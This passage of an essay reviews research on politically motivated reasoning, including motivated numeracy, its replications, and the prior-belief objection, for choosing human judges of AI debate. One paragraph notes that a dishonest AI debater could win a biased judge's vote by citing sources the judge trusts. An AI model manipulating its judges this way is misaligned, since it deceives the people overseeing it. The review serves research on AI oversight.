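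The students' task was closer to judging a debate than reading a table is. They saw equal numbers of arguments from both sides and were told to be fair, yet the most knowledgeable students ended with more extreme opinions than they started with. Unlike the judge of an AI debate, they heard no replies to their objections. Taber and Lodge also found that when students could choose which arguments to read, knowledgeable ones chose their own side's 70 to 75% of the time. A debate would prevent this bias because the judge has to hear both sides.

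### Science literacy and climate risk

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) studied a much larger and more varied sample in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*. They asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, tested their knowledge of basic science with questions such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and gave them 14 mathematical problems. If people underestimate climate risk because they don't understand the science, those with higher scores should have been more worried, but they were very slightly less worried.

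This average combined opposite trends in the two main cultural groups. Higher scores went with more worry about climate change among egalitarian communitarians and less among hierarchical individualists. The groups therefore differed most among the people who knew the most science and were best with numbers. The same was true of opinions about nuclear power.

The trends were weak, however. The correlation between test scores and concern was 0.08 among egalitarian communitarians and −0.12 among hierarchical individualists. Even the stronger correlation accounts for less than 2% of the variation in concern within its group. Worldview mattered far more, with average risk ratings of 7.4 for egalitarian communitarians and 3.15 for hierarchical individualists. Ability slightly widened a division that mostly existed without it.

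This was a survey, so it shows a correlation but can't establish the cause. People who know more science may also read more political news and so have a clearer idea of what their side believes. Kahan and colleagues described their interpretation as provisional and called for experiments to test it. Judging by its title, *Numeracy does not polarize climate change judgments* (Cho, Cokely and colleagues, 2024) disputes the finding itself.

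### Cognitive reflection and a test of open-mindedness

Kahan ran an experiment of this kind in 2012 with 1,750 American adults, published in 2013. Participants took the three-question Cognitive Reflection Test. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and participants have to work out the price of the ball. The intuitive answer is ten cents, but the correct answer is five. Only 13% of participants answered this question correctly.

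Kahan then told all the participants that psychologists use the test to measure how reflective and open-minded people are, and asked them whether it was good evidence of those traits. A control group read nothing more. Some of the others also read that people who accept climate change had scored higher in a recent study, and some read that people who reject it had scored higher.

In the control group, people on the left and right had the same opinion of the test. In the other two groups, people thought better of the test when they were told that their own side had done well on it. This bias was about equally strong on both sides. The participants had all taken the same test and knew little about it beyond the description they were given. Because Kahan had assigned the descriptions at random, the descriptions must have caused these differences.

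The evidence about ability is weaker. When participants read that climate sceptics had scored higher, the political divide was 28 percentage points wider among people who had answered two questions correctly than among people who had answered none, with a margin of error of 19 points. When they read that climate sceptics had scored lower, it was only 8 points wider, which could easily be due to chance. Kahan suggested that the claim that sceptics are open-minded was less familiar, so less reflective people may have missed what it implied about their side. This explanation is reasonable, but he proposed it after seeing the results, and his theory had predicted a wider divide in both groups.

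### Ability as something measured

In a later overview, *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, Kahan wrote that experiments had "caught" people "in the act" of using advanced reasoning to protect their identities. This is too strong, because researchers can randomly assign a table or a description but not a person's numeracy, political knowledge or habit of reflection. The experiments on gun bans and cognitive reflection show that changing what the evidence implied changed how partisans judged it. But the finding about ability comes from comparing different people, who may also differ in how strongly they feel about politics or how much they already know about the issue. Taber and Lodge likewise called their own design "quasi-experimental" because they had measured knowledge and prior attitudes instead of assigning them.

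These tests may also fail to measure the quality that matters most in a judge, which is the willingness to give up a belief they care about. Someone can be good at arithmetic, or quick to notice a trick question, and still lack this willingness. Psychologists measure it separately, as actively open-minded thinking. Kahan acknowledged in 2013 that nobody had settled whether people who score highly on that measure show more political bias or less. In 2017, he and his co-authors allowed that some people may have a disposition that protects them from this bias, but they thought such people were rare and that tests of numeracy or science knowledge would not identify them.

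## Whether the numeracy finding replicates

In Kahan's experiment, partisans read the gun table more accurately when its figures supported their political views, which researchers call the congeniality effect. This gap was wider among more numerate people, a pattern known as motivated numeracy. Either result could hold without the other, so each needs its own test. If only the congeniality effect is real, skilled judges of an AI debate are still biased, but recruiting them does not make the bias worse.

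Researchers have since repeated the experiment on several samples of Americans, usually with changes. Most found a congeniality effect, though often a much smaller one than the original 25 to 45 points. Few found clear evidence that the effect grows with numeracy.

### Kahan's dispute with Ballarini and Sloman

Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, gave 76 Brown University undergraduates nine problems each. Six problems were about political issues such as gun control and affirmative action, and three were neutral. The 55 students in the main analysis did better when the correct answer was congenial. Numerate students did better overall, but numeracy did not widen the gap between problems with congenial and uncongenial answers. Among students who saw the problems in the ordinary form, the gap was 25 points in the more numerate half and 26 points in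 the less numerate half.

Ballarini and Sloman reported in their abstract that they had failed to replicate motivated numeracy, and Kahan objected by email. The statistician Andrew Gelman published the exchange in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018). Kahan argued that the study had too few people, with too little variety in their politics and numeracy, to count as a replication. Sloman at first agreed that it had not failed to replicate "any specific study" of Kahan's, but he then stood by the published claim because he and Ballarini had expected to see the original pattern and did not. Gelman sided with Kahan about the wording.

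Mark Brandt, a psychologist who has written guidelines for replications, made a similar case on the Cultural Cognition Project's website. Asking each student many questions gives a better estimate of how one kind of problem differs from another, but it doesn't add conservatives or people who are bad with numbers to the sample. Only 1% of the students called themselves conservative, which also weakens the paper's evidence for the congeniality effect. In a sample of liberals, the congenial gun table is always the one in which gun control works, so a general expectation that gun control works would produce the same result as political bias.

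Kahan and Ellen Peters replied more formally in *Rumors of the "Non-Replication" of the "Motivated Numeracy Effect" are Greatly Exaggerated* (2017). According to the Cultural Cognition Project's summary of the paper, they argued that Ballarini and Sloman's study lacked statistical power and reported that they had repeated the experiment themselves with positive results. Their replication used a large online sample and is the most direct support for motivated numeracy since the original study. But two of the original researchers ran it, and an independent replication would be more convincing.

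The most useful part of Ballarini and Sloman's study for AI debate is a condition in which students had to choose the best of several interpretations of the data before answering. One interpretation compared the proportions correctly, and the others described the tempting shortcuts. The more numerate students were right 68% of the time in this condition, compared with 43% without the interpretations, and their congeniality gap fell from 25 points to 3. But the less numerate students' accuracy fell from 28% to 13%.

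A debate also puts a correct and an incorrect interpretation side by side, so the result suggests that able judges can use an honest debater's argument even when it is unwelcome, while judges who can't follow the argument may end up more confused. The sample is as much a problem here as for motivated numeracy. About a third of the more numerate students in this condition also reported suspicions about the study's purpose, and some guessed that it was testing their bias.

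### Larger samples and other issues

*COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) found neither a congeniality effect nor motivated numeracy. The study recruited 1,500 Americans online in the last week of October 2020, just before the presidential election. Each person read a table about skin cream and one about the pandemic. The pandemic table covered lockdowns, masks, vaccine side effects, hydroxychloroquine or, as a neutral comparison, whether a dry cough is more common in COVID-19 than in flu. Among the 1,114 Democrats and Republicans, the two parties were about equally accurate on every table.

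People's expectations mattered far more. When the cough table showed that a dry cough was more common in COVID-19, 84% read it correctly. When Maguire and colleagues reversed the headings, 91% got it wrong. The numbers were the same and neither party had a stake in the answer, so most participants evidently answered from what they already believed about the disease.

This is the clearest American failure to find a congeniality effect, but it doesn't rule out a small one. The combined analysis of the four political topics had 880 participants, about half reading congenial tables and half uncongenial ones, so the difference in accuracy has a margin of error of nearly 7 percentage points. Maguire and colleagues also had to guess which answer each party would prefer. They expected Democrats to welcome evidence of vaccine side effects, because prominent Democrats had expressed doubts about a vaccine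 released under President Trump. If many Democrats already favoured vaccination, the test would miss some of the bias.

Three of the four researchers had earlier worked on *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson, Andersson and colleagues, who fixed their analysis plan in advance. Maguire and colleagues say that replication failed to support motivated numeracy, while Stagnaro and colleagues call its results mixed.

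*The role of motivated science reception and numeracy* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel, 2021) reports an experiment with 417 Americans, of whom 331 were Republicans selected to cover the whole range of opinion on mask mandates. Everyone read two fictional studies of masks in schools, one showing that a mandate reduced infections and the other that it increased them. Participants leaned towards whichever study agreed with their attitude. This bias did not grow with numeracy, and if anything it was slightly weaker among numerate people. Because most participants were Republicans, the bias reflected people's own opinions of masks more than their party's position. Only about half of the most numerate participants read the tables correctly.

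People can make honest mistakes when reading a difficult table, so Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020) varied the difficulty in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*. They recruited 1,202 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave each six tables. Four were about guns, health insurance, welfare and climate change, and two were neutral. The easiest version of the skin-cream table showed that 20 of 30 treated patients and 15 of 30 untreated patients had improved, with the totals printed beside these numbers.

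Participants were more accurate on congenial tables at every level of difficulty, including the easiest. Numerate people were more accurate overall, but their congeniality gap was the same size as everyone else's. By an oversight, comparing the two numbers in the top row always gave the correct answer, whereas Kahan's proposed mechanism depends on that shortcut giving the wrong one. The study is therefore a weak test of the mechanism, but it does show that the congeniality effect can occur even when the shortcut works. This suggests that an honest debater may not be able to remove the effect by doing the arithmetic for the judge.

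Baker and colleagues could not tell whether participants had misread the easy tables or had knowingly given the answer they preferred.

### Paying people to be accurate

Paying people for correct answers can help separate these explanations, since it should affect people who know the right answer more than people who have already misread the table. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) tried this with questions about the state of the economy in two nationally representative surveys. Payments and on-screen appeals to be accurate each reduced the differences between Democrats and Republicans. Some of the original disagreement therefore came from how people chose to answer.

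Khanna and Sood applied the method to the gun table in *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning* (2018). They announced the payment only after participants had seen the figures, so it could affect what people reported more than how they first read the table. They concluded that part of the congeniality effect comes from people who understand an uncongenial result but give a congenial answer. Participants also remembered the figures with little bias. But paying them to report uncongenial facts made them more biased about whether the study was credible, a shift that Khanna and Sood compared to whack-a-mole.

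For AI debate, this shift limits what payment can achieve. A judge who admits that the figures favour the other side can still decide the debate on whether the study behind them is credible, and there may be no agreed answer about credibility on which to base the payment. The study that found this shift provides little evidence about motivated numeracy, because its sample had no participants with low numeracy and only 17% were conservatives.

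In *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022) offered payment before people saw the table, when it could still encourage them to read more carefully. They surveyed 3,050 Americans in May 2021 about whether mask mandates had reduced COVID-19 cases. About two thirds could earn a dollar for the correct answer. Overall accuracy was around 42% with or without payment. A dollar is a small reward, but the result suggests that many people could not read the table.

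Their evidence on motivated numeracy is mixed. These are their estimates of the chance of a correct answer:

| Group | Uncongenial table | Congenial table | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid, low numeracy | 41% | 45% | 4 points |
| Unpaid, high numeracy | 34% | 49% | 15 points |
| Paid, low numeracy | 40% | 39% | −1 point |
| Paid, high numeracy | 40% | 49% | 9 points |

The gap was wider at high numeracy in both the paid and unpaid groups, but the difference was statistically significant only in the paid group, which had twice as many participants. Stagnaro and colleagues list this study among the failures to replicate. That is fair to its planned test on unpaid participants, but it omits that the estimates in both groups were in the same direction as Kahan's.

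The congeniality effect appeared only when the numeracy test came after the table, not before it. Perhaps doing a few arithmetic problems first made people more inclined to calculate. If so, a short exercise before a debate might help the judge. But Chung and colleagues also found that payment increased the bias of numerate participants when the test came first, which is hard to explain this way.

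### The test in a US probability sample

Kahan's main objection to the failed replications was that their samples were small or unrepresentative. Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to meet this objection. They recruited 2,355 people, twice as many as in the original, from AmeriSpeak, a panel drawn from a random sample of American households rather than from volunteers. One of the original researchers confirmed to them that the panel was representative enough. Stagnaro's team registered their analysis plan in advance and ran the study in January 2022.

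Each participant gave their position on one of five issues (gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes) and took a nine-question numeracy test. They then read about a fictional study that compared cities with and without a policy on that issue, and had to say whether the policy had increased or decreased an outcome such as gun deaths. The tables of results contained the same four numbers as in Kahan's experiment.

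Participants showed a clear congeniality effect. They were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics (confidence interval 5.2 to 13.5 points). This is well under half of the smaller gap in the original experiment, but the sample's size and quality make it the best available estimate for Americans reading tables of this kind.

Stagnaro and colleagues also checked whether prior beliefs could explain the effect of political identity. People were about 6 points more likely to be right when the answer matched their prior belief, but controlling for prior belief reduced that effect of political identity only from 9.3 to 8.1 points. A survey question measures belief imperfectly, so prior belief may still explain some of the remaining 8.1 points, but probably not all of them, given how little the estimate moved.

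Motivated numeracy did not appear in the replication. In the original experiment, numeracy improved people's reading of uncongenial tables only about a fifth as much as it improved their reading of congenial ones. In the replication, the estimated effect of numeracy on accuracy was almost the same for both, at 0.111 for congenial tables and 0.110 for uncongenial ones. The null result held for both liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans.

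Some of the paper's printed confidence intervals contain errors, and one does not contain its own estimate. The interval for the difference between the two effects of numeracy has an upper limit of 0.0043, probably a misprint for 0.043. Even if the difference were 0.043, numeracy would help with uncongenial tables more than half as much as with congenial ones, so the correction would not change the conclusion.

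The result for gun control was the reverse of Kahan's. The congeniality effect was 19 points among the less numerate half of participants who saw that issue, and only 2 points among the more numerate half. With only about 470 participants per issue, this difference could be due to chance, as could the one for taxation, which went in Kahan's direction. It would therefore be rash to conclude that numeracy reduces bias about guns, but the result on Kahan's original issue doesn't support the claim that numeracy increases it.

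The American studies with known samples compare as follows.

| Study | Participants | Issues | Congeniality effect | Wider with numeracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 | Gun bans | Yes, 25 to 45 points | Yes |
| Ballarini and Sloman | 55 students analysed | Three issues | Yes, but nearly all were liberal | No, but very low power |
| Baker and colleagues | 1,202 | Four issues | Yes | No |
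| Maguire and colleagues | 1,114 partisans | COVID-19 | No | No |
| Hutmacher and colleagues | 417, mostly Republicans | School mask mandates | Yes, by personal attitude | No |
| Chung and colleagues | 3,050 | Mask mandates | Yes, but only with the table first | Unclear |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 | Five issues | Yes, 9 points | No |

### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict may arise because a widening gap is hard to measure. In the original design, motivated numeracy is a claim about how a participant's politics, their numeracy and the table they saw combine to affect their answer, which statisticians call a three-way interaction. Estimating it requires enough liberals and conservatives, at both high and low numeracy, reading each version of the table.

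Suppose N people each read one table, half of them a congenial one, and about half of all answers are correct. The standard error of the gap in accuracy between congenial and uncongenial tables is then about 1/√N. To estimate how much this gap widens with numeracy, we split the sample into a more numerate and a less numerate half, measure the gap in each and subtract. This doubles the standard error to about 2/√N, so measuring the widening as precisely as the gap itself takes about four times as many people.

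About 555 people saw a gun table in Kahan's experiment, which gives a margin of error of roughly 17 points for the widening. The margin is about 12 points for Chung's unpaid participants and 8 for Stagnaro's whole sample. For Ballarini and Sloman it is at least 27 points, even if we treat all 206 answers from their 55 students as independent. As Kahan said, their null result is therefore compatible with his estimate of 20 points. But his estimate was also very imprecise. A true widening of a few points would fit nearly all the evidence, including Kahan's, and would hardly matter for choosing judges.

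The widening could also be a floor effect. If a table is so hard that less numerate people get it wrong whatever it shows, politics can have little effect on their accuracy, and the gap can open up only among people with some chance of being right. Baker and colleagues suggest that the original tables may have left less numerate people guessing, which would make the widening partly a product of the test. But a floor effect cannot fully explain the widening, because less numerate partisans in the original study already had a gap of 25 points, and Stagnaro's tables used the same numbers without producing any widening.

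The numeracy tests also differed in how well they predicted accuracy. In the COVID-19 studies by Maguire's and Chung's teams, people with high scores were no better at reading the tables overall than people with low scores. Because the tests had not picked out people who were more skilled at this task, these studies could hardly show whether skilled people use their skill selectively. Stagnaro's study does not have this problem, since numeracy clearly predicted accuracy there.

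The choice of issue might matter too. Opinions about masks were only months old when some of these researchers asked about them, whereas Americans have argued about guns for decades. But Stagnaro and colleagues included guns along with four other issues that pretests had shown to be highly divisive. A defender of motivated numeracy could reply that they asked about gun deaths in 2022, while Kahan asked about concealed handguns and crime in 2013. If the effect depends on such small differences, it is too unreliable to predict how judges will behave across the many topics of AI debates.

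### The wider sophistication effect

Surveys of people's existing opinions provide some of the support for the broader sophistication effect, which covers knowledge and reasoning ability of any kind. The Cultural Cognition Project reports that religious and non-religious Americans disagreed more about human evolution if they scored well on the Cognitive Reflection Test. In another of its studies, political disagreement about climate change was greater among people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, which counts against choosing judges by that measure.

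Hutmacher and colleagues cite Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), who similarly found that more educated and scientifically literate participants had more polarised beliefs on controversial scientific topics. Cho and colleagues reject the claim that more numerate people are more polarised on climate change, so the survey evidence is not unanimous either.

Even where such a pattern is real, it may arise only because able people know better what their side believes, as in the earlier survey on climate risk. They could still read any given table as fairly as everyone else.

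Experiments on how people weigh evidence give the sophistication effect less support. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argued in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2021) that people who reason well may rely more on their prior beliefs, and that researchers had mistaken this for group loyalty. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists their work among the studies that did not find Kahan's effect. Stagnaro and colleagues also tested this alternative and found no sign that numerate people relied more on their prior beliefs.

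Baker and colleagues review other work by the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West, who found that people favour their own side's evidence about equally whatever their cognitive ability. Chung and colleagues describe a more encouraging experiment by Mérola and Hitt (2016), in which people with better scientific literacy were more persuaded than others by figures sponsored by the opposing party.

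Science curiosity, meaning an interest in science for its own sake, may reduce the bias. Kahan's group at the Cultural Cognition Project reports that people with more of it were more willing to engage with information that went against their politics. Science curiosity is different from being good at science, and a numeracy test would not detect it.

### The premise that ability does not remove the bias

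One premise of the argument against relying on human judges is that ability and expertise do not remove identity-protective cognition. The argument does not require ability to make the bias worse, so the failure of motivated numeracy to replicate does not undermine this premise, provided that numerate people are still biased. They were biased in Stagnaro's whole sample, about as much as everyone else, and Baker and colleagues found the same with easier tables.

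Stagnaro's figures do change the practical advice on choosing judges. Kahan's original figures implied a trade-off between numerate people's greater accuracy and their greater bias, but on Stagnaro's, numerate judges are more accurate about both congenial and uncongenial evidence. It therefore makes sense to recruit them for any debate that depends on statistics, though we shouldn't expect this to make the verdicts politically neutral.

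How much bias would remain is harder to say. The 9-point gap comes from people who read a table with nobody to explain it. Ballarini and Sloman's numerate students nearly lost their bias when they saw the correct interpretation beside the wrong ones, but Baker's participants were biased even about tables that needed little explanation. The premise also covers expertise, but these experiments have almost no bearing on it because they measured numeracy in students and members of the public, not the knowledge and habits of people who weigh evidence for a living.

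## Motivated reasoning or different prior beliefs

According to the theory of identity-protective cognition, people read evidence in a biased way because they want to stay in good standing with their group. But members of different groups also hold different prior beliefs and trust different sources. Someone who wanted only to be right would take both into account, and so could judge a study differently from an equally honest person in another group. The first premise of the argument against human judges is that people weigh evidence partly by how well it fits their group identity. If differences in prior beliefs and trust explain the experimental results instead, anyone who draws that premise from them is mistaking a difference in background for a bias.

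The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath raised this objection in 2019 against research on opinions about climate change. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, trace the difficulty back to at least 1993. It is usually called observational equivalence, because honest and motivated reasoners can behave exactly alike.

### Two honest readers of one study

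People who want accurate beliefs have to weigh a study's findings by how reliable they think the source is. They judge reliability from experience, which differs between groups, so different groups will give the same study different weights. An experimenter who sees only that the weights differ by group can't tell whether trust in the source or motivated reasoning produced the difference.

Suppose a careful study reaches the right conclusion 90% of the time, and a careless one is right half the time. Ruth and Carl both think there is a 50% chance that a handgun ban reduced crime. A university then publishes a study finding that the ban reduced crime. Ruth thinks there is a 90% chance that a study from this university is careful, and Carl thinks the chance is 20%.

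For Ruth, the probability of this finding is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86 if the ban worked, and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14 if it didn't, so her likelihood ratio is about 6:1. For Carl, the probabilities are 0.58 and 0.42, a ratio of only 1.4:1. Next, a gun owners' association publishes a study finding that the ban failed. Carl gives this study a 90% chance of being careful, and Ruth gives it 20%. The table shows each person's probability that the ban worked.

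| | Ruth | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading anything | 50% | 50% |
| After the university's study alone | 86% | 58% |
| After the association's study alone | 42% | 14% |
| After both studies | 82% | 18% |

Ruth and Carl started in agreement, and neither wanted the ban to work or to fail. They read the same two studies and followed Bayes' rule, yet they ended up on opposite sides, and each would call one study good and the other poor.

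At least one of them is still badly wrong about how often the university's studies are careful. Bayes' rule specifies how people should use their trust in a source, but not how much trust they should start with.

### Why random assignment does not settle it

An experimenter might try to avoid the problem by keeping the source fixed and randomly varying only the conclusion. Kahan recommended this design and used it in his study of fictional experts. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) call it outcome switching and argue that it often fails to isolate the motive.

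Random assignment makes the groups of participants alike on average, so any difference in their judgements must come from changing the conclusion. To attribute that difference to political motivation, we also have to assume that the change affects judgements only through motivation, which Tappin and his co-authors call the excludability assumption. Switching the conclusion usually violates this assumption, because partisans normally also have reason to think an unwelcome conclusion is false.

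Suppose that Ruth and Carl now read a study by a team they have never heard of, and both give it a 50% chance of being careful. This time Ruth is already 80% sure that the ban worked, while Carl thinks there is only a 20% chance that it did. If the study finds that the ban worked, Ruth should raise her estimate that it is careful to 60%, and Carl should lower his to 34%. If the study finds that the ban failed, the two figures swap. A careful study is more likely than a careless one to reach a true conclusion, so a surprising conclusion is some evidence of carelessness. Ruth and Carl started with equal trust in the same source, but they still produced the pattern that researchers take as a sign of motivated reasoning.

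Tappin and colleagues make the same objection to party-cue experiments, in which participants get identical information about a policy, along with an endorsement from one party or the other. The endorsement can be evidence about the policy as well as a motive to agree.

The objection applies less directly to the gun table, which participants could read correctly without believing the study. But people who know they are bad at arithmetic may reasonably suspect they made a mistake when they get a surprising answer. The COVID-19 table about dry coughs showed how strong such expectations can be even when the answer favors neither political party.

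In *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, the philosophers Kathrin Glüer-Pagin and Levi Spectre explain Kahan's reply. He accepted that people's weighing of evidence correlates with their prior beliefs, but called the correlation spurious because he thought the wish to hold the group's beliefs causes both. He may be right, but a partisan could also have acquired the same prior belief honestly, and outcome switching gives the same result in either case.

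### Taking prior beliefs out of the experiment

Researchers can measure prior beliefs and control for them statistically. When Stagnaro's team did this, most of the effect of political identity remained, but their survey measured belief imperfectly, so some of the remaining effect may still come from prior beliefs. Controlling for a prior belief can also understate motivated reasoning, because if a motive shaped that belief, the control removes part of the influence the researchers want to measure.

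A cleverer design makes prior beliefs irrelevant to the correct answer. Little and Nunnari describe one such experiment by the economist Michael Thaler (2024). Participants first gave their median estimate of a quantity, the value they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A source that might be lying then told them that the real figure was above or below that value. By the participant's own estimate, a truthful source and a lying one were each 50% likely to say "above", so the message gave no evidence of whether the source was truthful, whatever the participant had believed beforehand. Yet people trusted a source more when its message moved them towards a belief they preferred. Differences in prior belief cannot explain this, though few real arguments take such an artificial form.

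Tyler Hubeny and colleagues (2026) used a simpler way to remove differences in prior beliefs, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* They gave more than 600 Americans a fake personality test, then randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants judged whether statements were true, such as a claim that Spain had produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece. Because assignment was random, the teams knew equally much about both countries, but people accepted flattering statements about their own team more readily and unflattering ones less readily.

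This is good evidence that belonging to a group can bias judgement even when prior beliefs play no part. It is weaker evidence of how large the bias is among real partisans. Their bias could be larger, because a political party matters much more to people than a team invented a few minutes earlier. It could also be smaller, because most participants probably had no idea who had won more Nobel Prizes, and so had no reason not to guess in favour of their own team.

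### Switching the motive on and off

Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that researchers can settle the dispute only by manipulating the desire to reach a particular conclusion, and that nobody has yet done so cleanly. Little and Nunnari came close by changing the order in which people received information. A Bayesian should reach the same belief whatever order the same information arrives in, but a motivated partisan can dismiss awkward arguments on first reading only if they already know which answer their party favours.

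In their first study, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered six real ballot propositions. For each one, they saw politicians from one party endorsing it and politicians from the other opposing it, and they read a short argument for or against it. Half the time the endorsements came first. If partisans were filtering the arguments, their own party's endorsement should have had more effect when it came first, but it did not. The participants still showed the usual signs of bias. They rated arguments that fitted their prior beliefs about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, and an endorsement from their own party influenced them more than twice as much as a favourable argument. An experimenter who had measured only the ratings might have reported motivated reasoning.

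In the second study, the researchers left out political parties and randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. When people learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. When they learned their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12%. Knowing which side they would argue seems to have changed how people processed the information. Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing may matter more than partisanship.

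That would be good news for AI debate, where the debaters argue and the judge only evaluates. But Little and Nunnari chose propositions that have supporters in both parties and so are unlikely to mark group membership. Their method would be hard to apply to gun control, because most Americans know their party's position before an experiment starts.

Other researchers have made the setting more hostile, on the theory that people defend their identity harder when it is attacked. Their results conflict. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* supports the theory, as its title indicates. Its experiments used information about the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law. *Simple Logic Warnings Improve Climate Argumentation Across Prior Beliefs and Political Identities* reports the opposite from three studies with 3,000 participants. In neutral settings,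 prior beliefs had the largest influence on how people judged arguments about climate change, and partisanship had a smaller one. Partisan attacks made people rely less on their prior beliefs and rate arguments on their own side lower, and did not increase partisan bias.

### Motivation to reason without motivated reasoning

The philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre argue that motivated numeracy would not provide special support for identity-protective cognition even if it replicated. Kahan had taken it as such support, which made it seem like a way to distinguish motivated reasoning from different prior beliefs. In his explanation, the wish to protect an identity makes numerate partisans check an unwelcome first impression, but it doesn't distort their calculation or the weight they give the result. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre call this motivation to reason, as opposed to motivated reasoning.

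The other half of the explanation doesn't show why numerate people, who often check their first impression of the skin-cream table, where nothing is at stake, would stop checking when the gun table seems to favour their side. They can't be avoiding a threat they have recognised, because they would have to do the sum to discover it. They may be afraid of what they might find, but then they are choosing not to look for evidence, which is different from misjudging evidence they have. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre do not claim to know the true mechanism. They need only show that Kahan's explanation is plausible and contains no motivated reasoning, since the numeracy result then can't count as special evidence for motivated reasoning.

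Selective checking is harmful even if every calculation is correct, because a person who checks only unwelcome figures will end up with beliefs that favour their side.

### Prior belief against the quality of an argument

Most debates contain arguments in prose, and prior beliefs have a large effect on how people judge them. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) summarises three experiments on everyday political arguments, which the psychologists Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann (2026) reported in *Cognition*. Participants said how strongly they believed claims such as "Abortions should be legal in the U.S." and rated an argument about each one. Good arguments offered statistics or a causal explanation, while bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. People rated the good arguments higher, but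 whether an argument agreed with their beliefs affected their ratings roughly three times as much as its quality did.

The third experiment included arguments that contradicted themselves. The left-wing and right-wing versions used nearly the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Participants on each side preferred the version that ended with their own view. A related paper, *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024), includes an example in which a defense of legal abortion is interrupted halfway through by the claim that abortion makes human lives seem disposable.

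These experiments show that prior beliefs affect how people judge arguments, but they don't show why. Nobody manipulated the participants' identities, and their beliefs may have come from their groups or from honest reading. A follow-up, *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025), notes that the effect need not be irrational, since a Bayesian account of argument also gives prior beliefs a role. The researchers suspected that an argument that fits someone's beliefs brings supporting knowledge to mind, which makes the argument seem stronger. A surprise memory test gave this idea little support.

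The follow-up's figures let us estimate when belief would outweigh quality in a debate. The 112 participants rated good arguments 0.68 points higher than self-contradictory ones on a six-point scale, and each step up the seven-point belief scale added 0.20 points. Suppose a judge reads a good argument for a claim they consider extremely false and a self-contradictory argument for the opposite claim. The two claims are six steps apart on the belief scale, so the self-contradictory argument would gain 1.2 points from belief and be rated higher, despite the good argument's 0.68-point advantage in quality. If the judge were only one step from neutral, belief would add only 0.4 points and the good argument would be rated higher. Belief would start to outweigh quality a little under two steps from neutral, on a scale that runs three steps each way.

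This estimate is rough because participants read only one argument on each topic and no rebuttal. An opponent in a debate would presumably point out the contradiction. The follow-up also showed no sign that people became worse at telling good arguments from bad when they disagreed with the conclusion. Better arguments were still more persuasive to these readers, though often not enough to overcome their beliefs.

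### What a debater could do about each cause

A dishonest debater can exploit a judge with mistaken beliefs almost as easily as one with a motive. It can win Carl's vote against the ban just by citing the gun owners' association. So debate isn't safe even if the objection from prior beliefs is right, but what an honest debater can do in reply would be different.

If the university is in fact careful, Carl's problem is that he distrusts a good source. He was at 58% after the university's study. If the honest debater then finds a study by the association itself that also concludes the ban worked, Carl moves to 89%. The debater could also give him reasons to trust the university, such as a record of findings that other teams have confirmed. Information also seems to reduce the influence of party loyalty. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay,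 2026) examined what weakens the influence of party endorsements. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), clear information about a policy weakened it, but encouraging people to think harder made no measurable difference.

If Carl had a stake in the answer, he might find fault with the association's study too, and with whatever the debater cited next. A remedy would then have to address that stake, for example by making sure his verdict can't hurt his standing with his friends, or by choosing a judge whose group has no position on the question.

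A judge's doubt about a single study is not enough to tell whether the judge is engaging in motivated reasoning or started with different prior beliefs. An honest judge who is very sure of the opposite answer will also doubt the first surprising study from a trusted source, but should change their mind as more such studies accumulate.

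## Professional judges, scientists and other experts

Researchers have mostly studied politically motivated reasoning in students and members of the public. People who weigh evidence for a living may resist it better, and the choice of judges for AI debate depends on what protects them. If a good general education is enough, many people would be suitable. If judges need to know the subject, every debate needs its own specialists. If they need training in how to judge, lawyers and court judges might do well on any topic.

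The best evidence that training helps comes from an experiment in which court judges decided two politically charged cases without favouring their own side. But the same judges disagreed about climate change along political lines, as everyone else did.

### Two cases about immigration and abortion

In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) asked 253 American court judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public to decide two imaginary cases. All the court judges served in state courts, about half hearing trials and half hearing appeals. Most of these judges had answered an invitation at a professional conference.

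In the water case, a group had left 400 refillable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve near the Mexican border. A statute made it illegal to deposit "junk" or "other debris" there, and participants had to decide whether the containers counted. Half the participants read that the group was helping migrants crossing the border illegally. The other half read that it was a construction crew that planned to drink the water while building a border fence.

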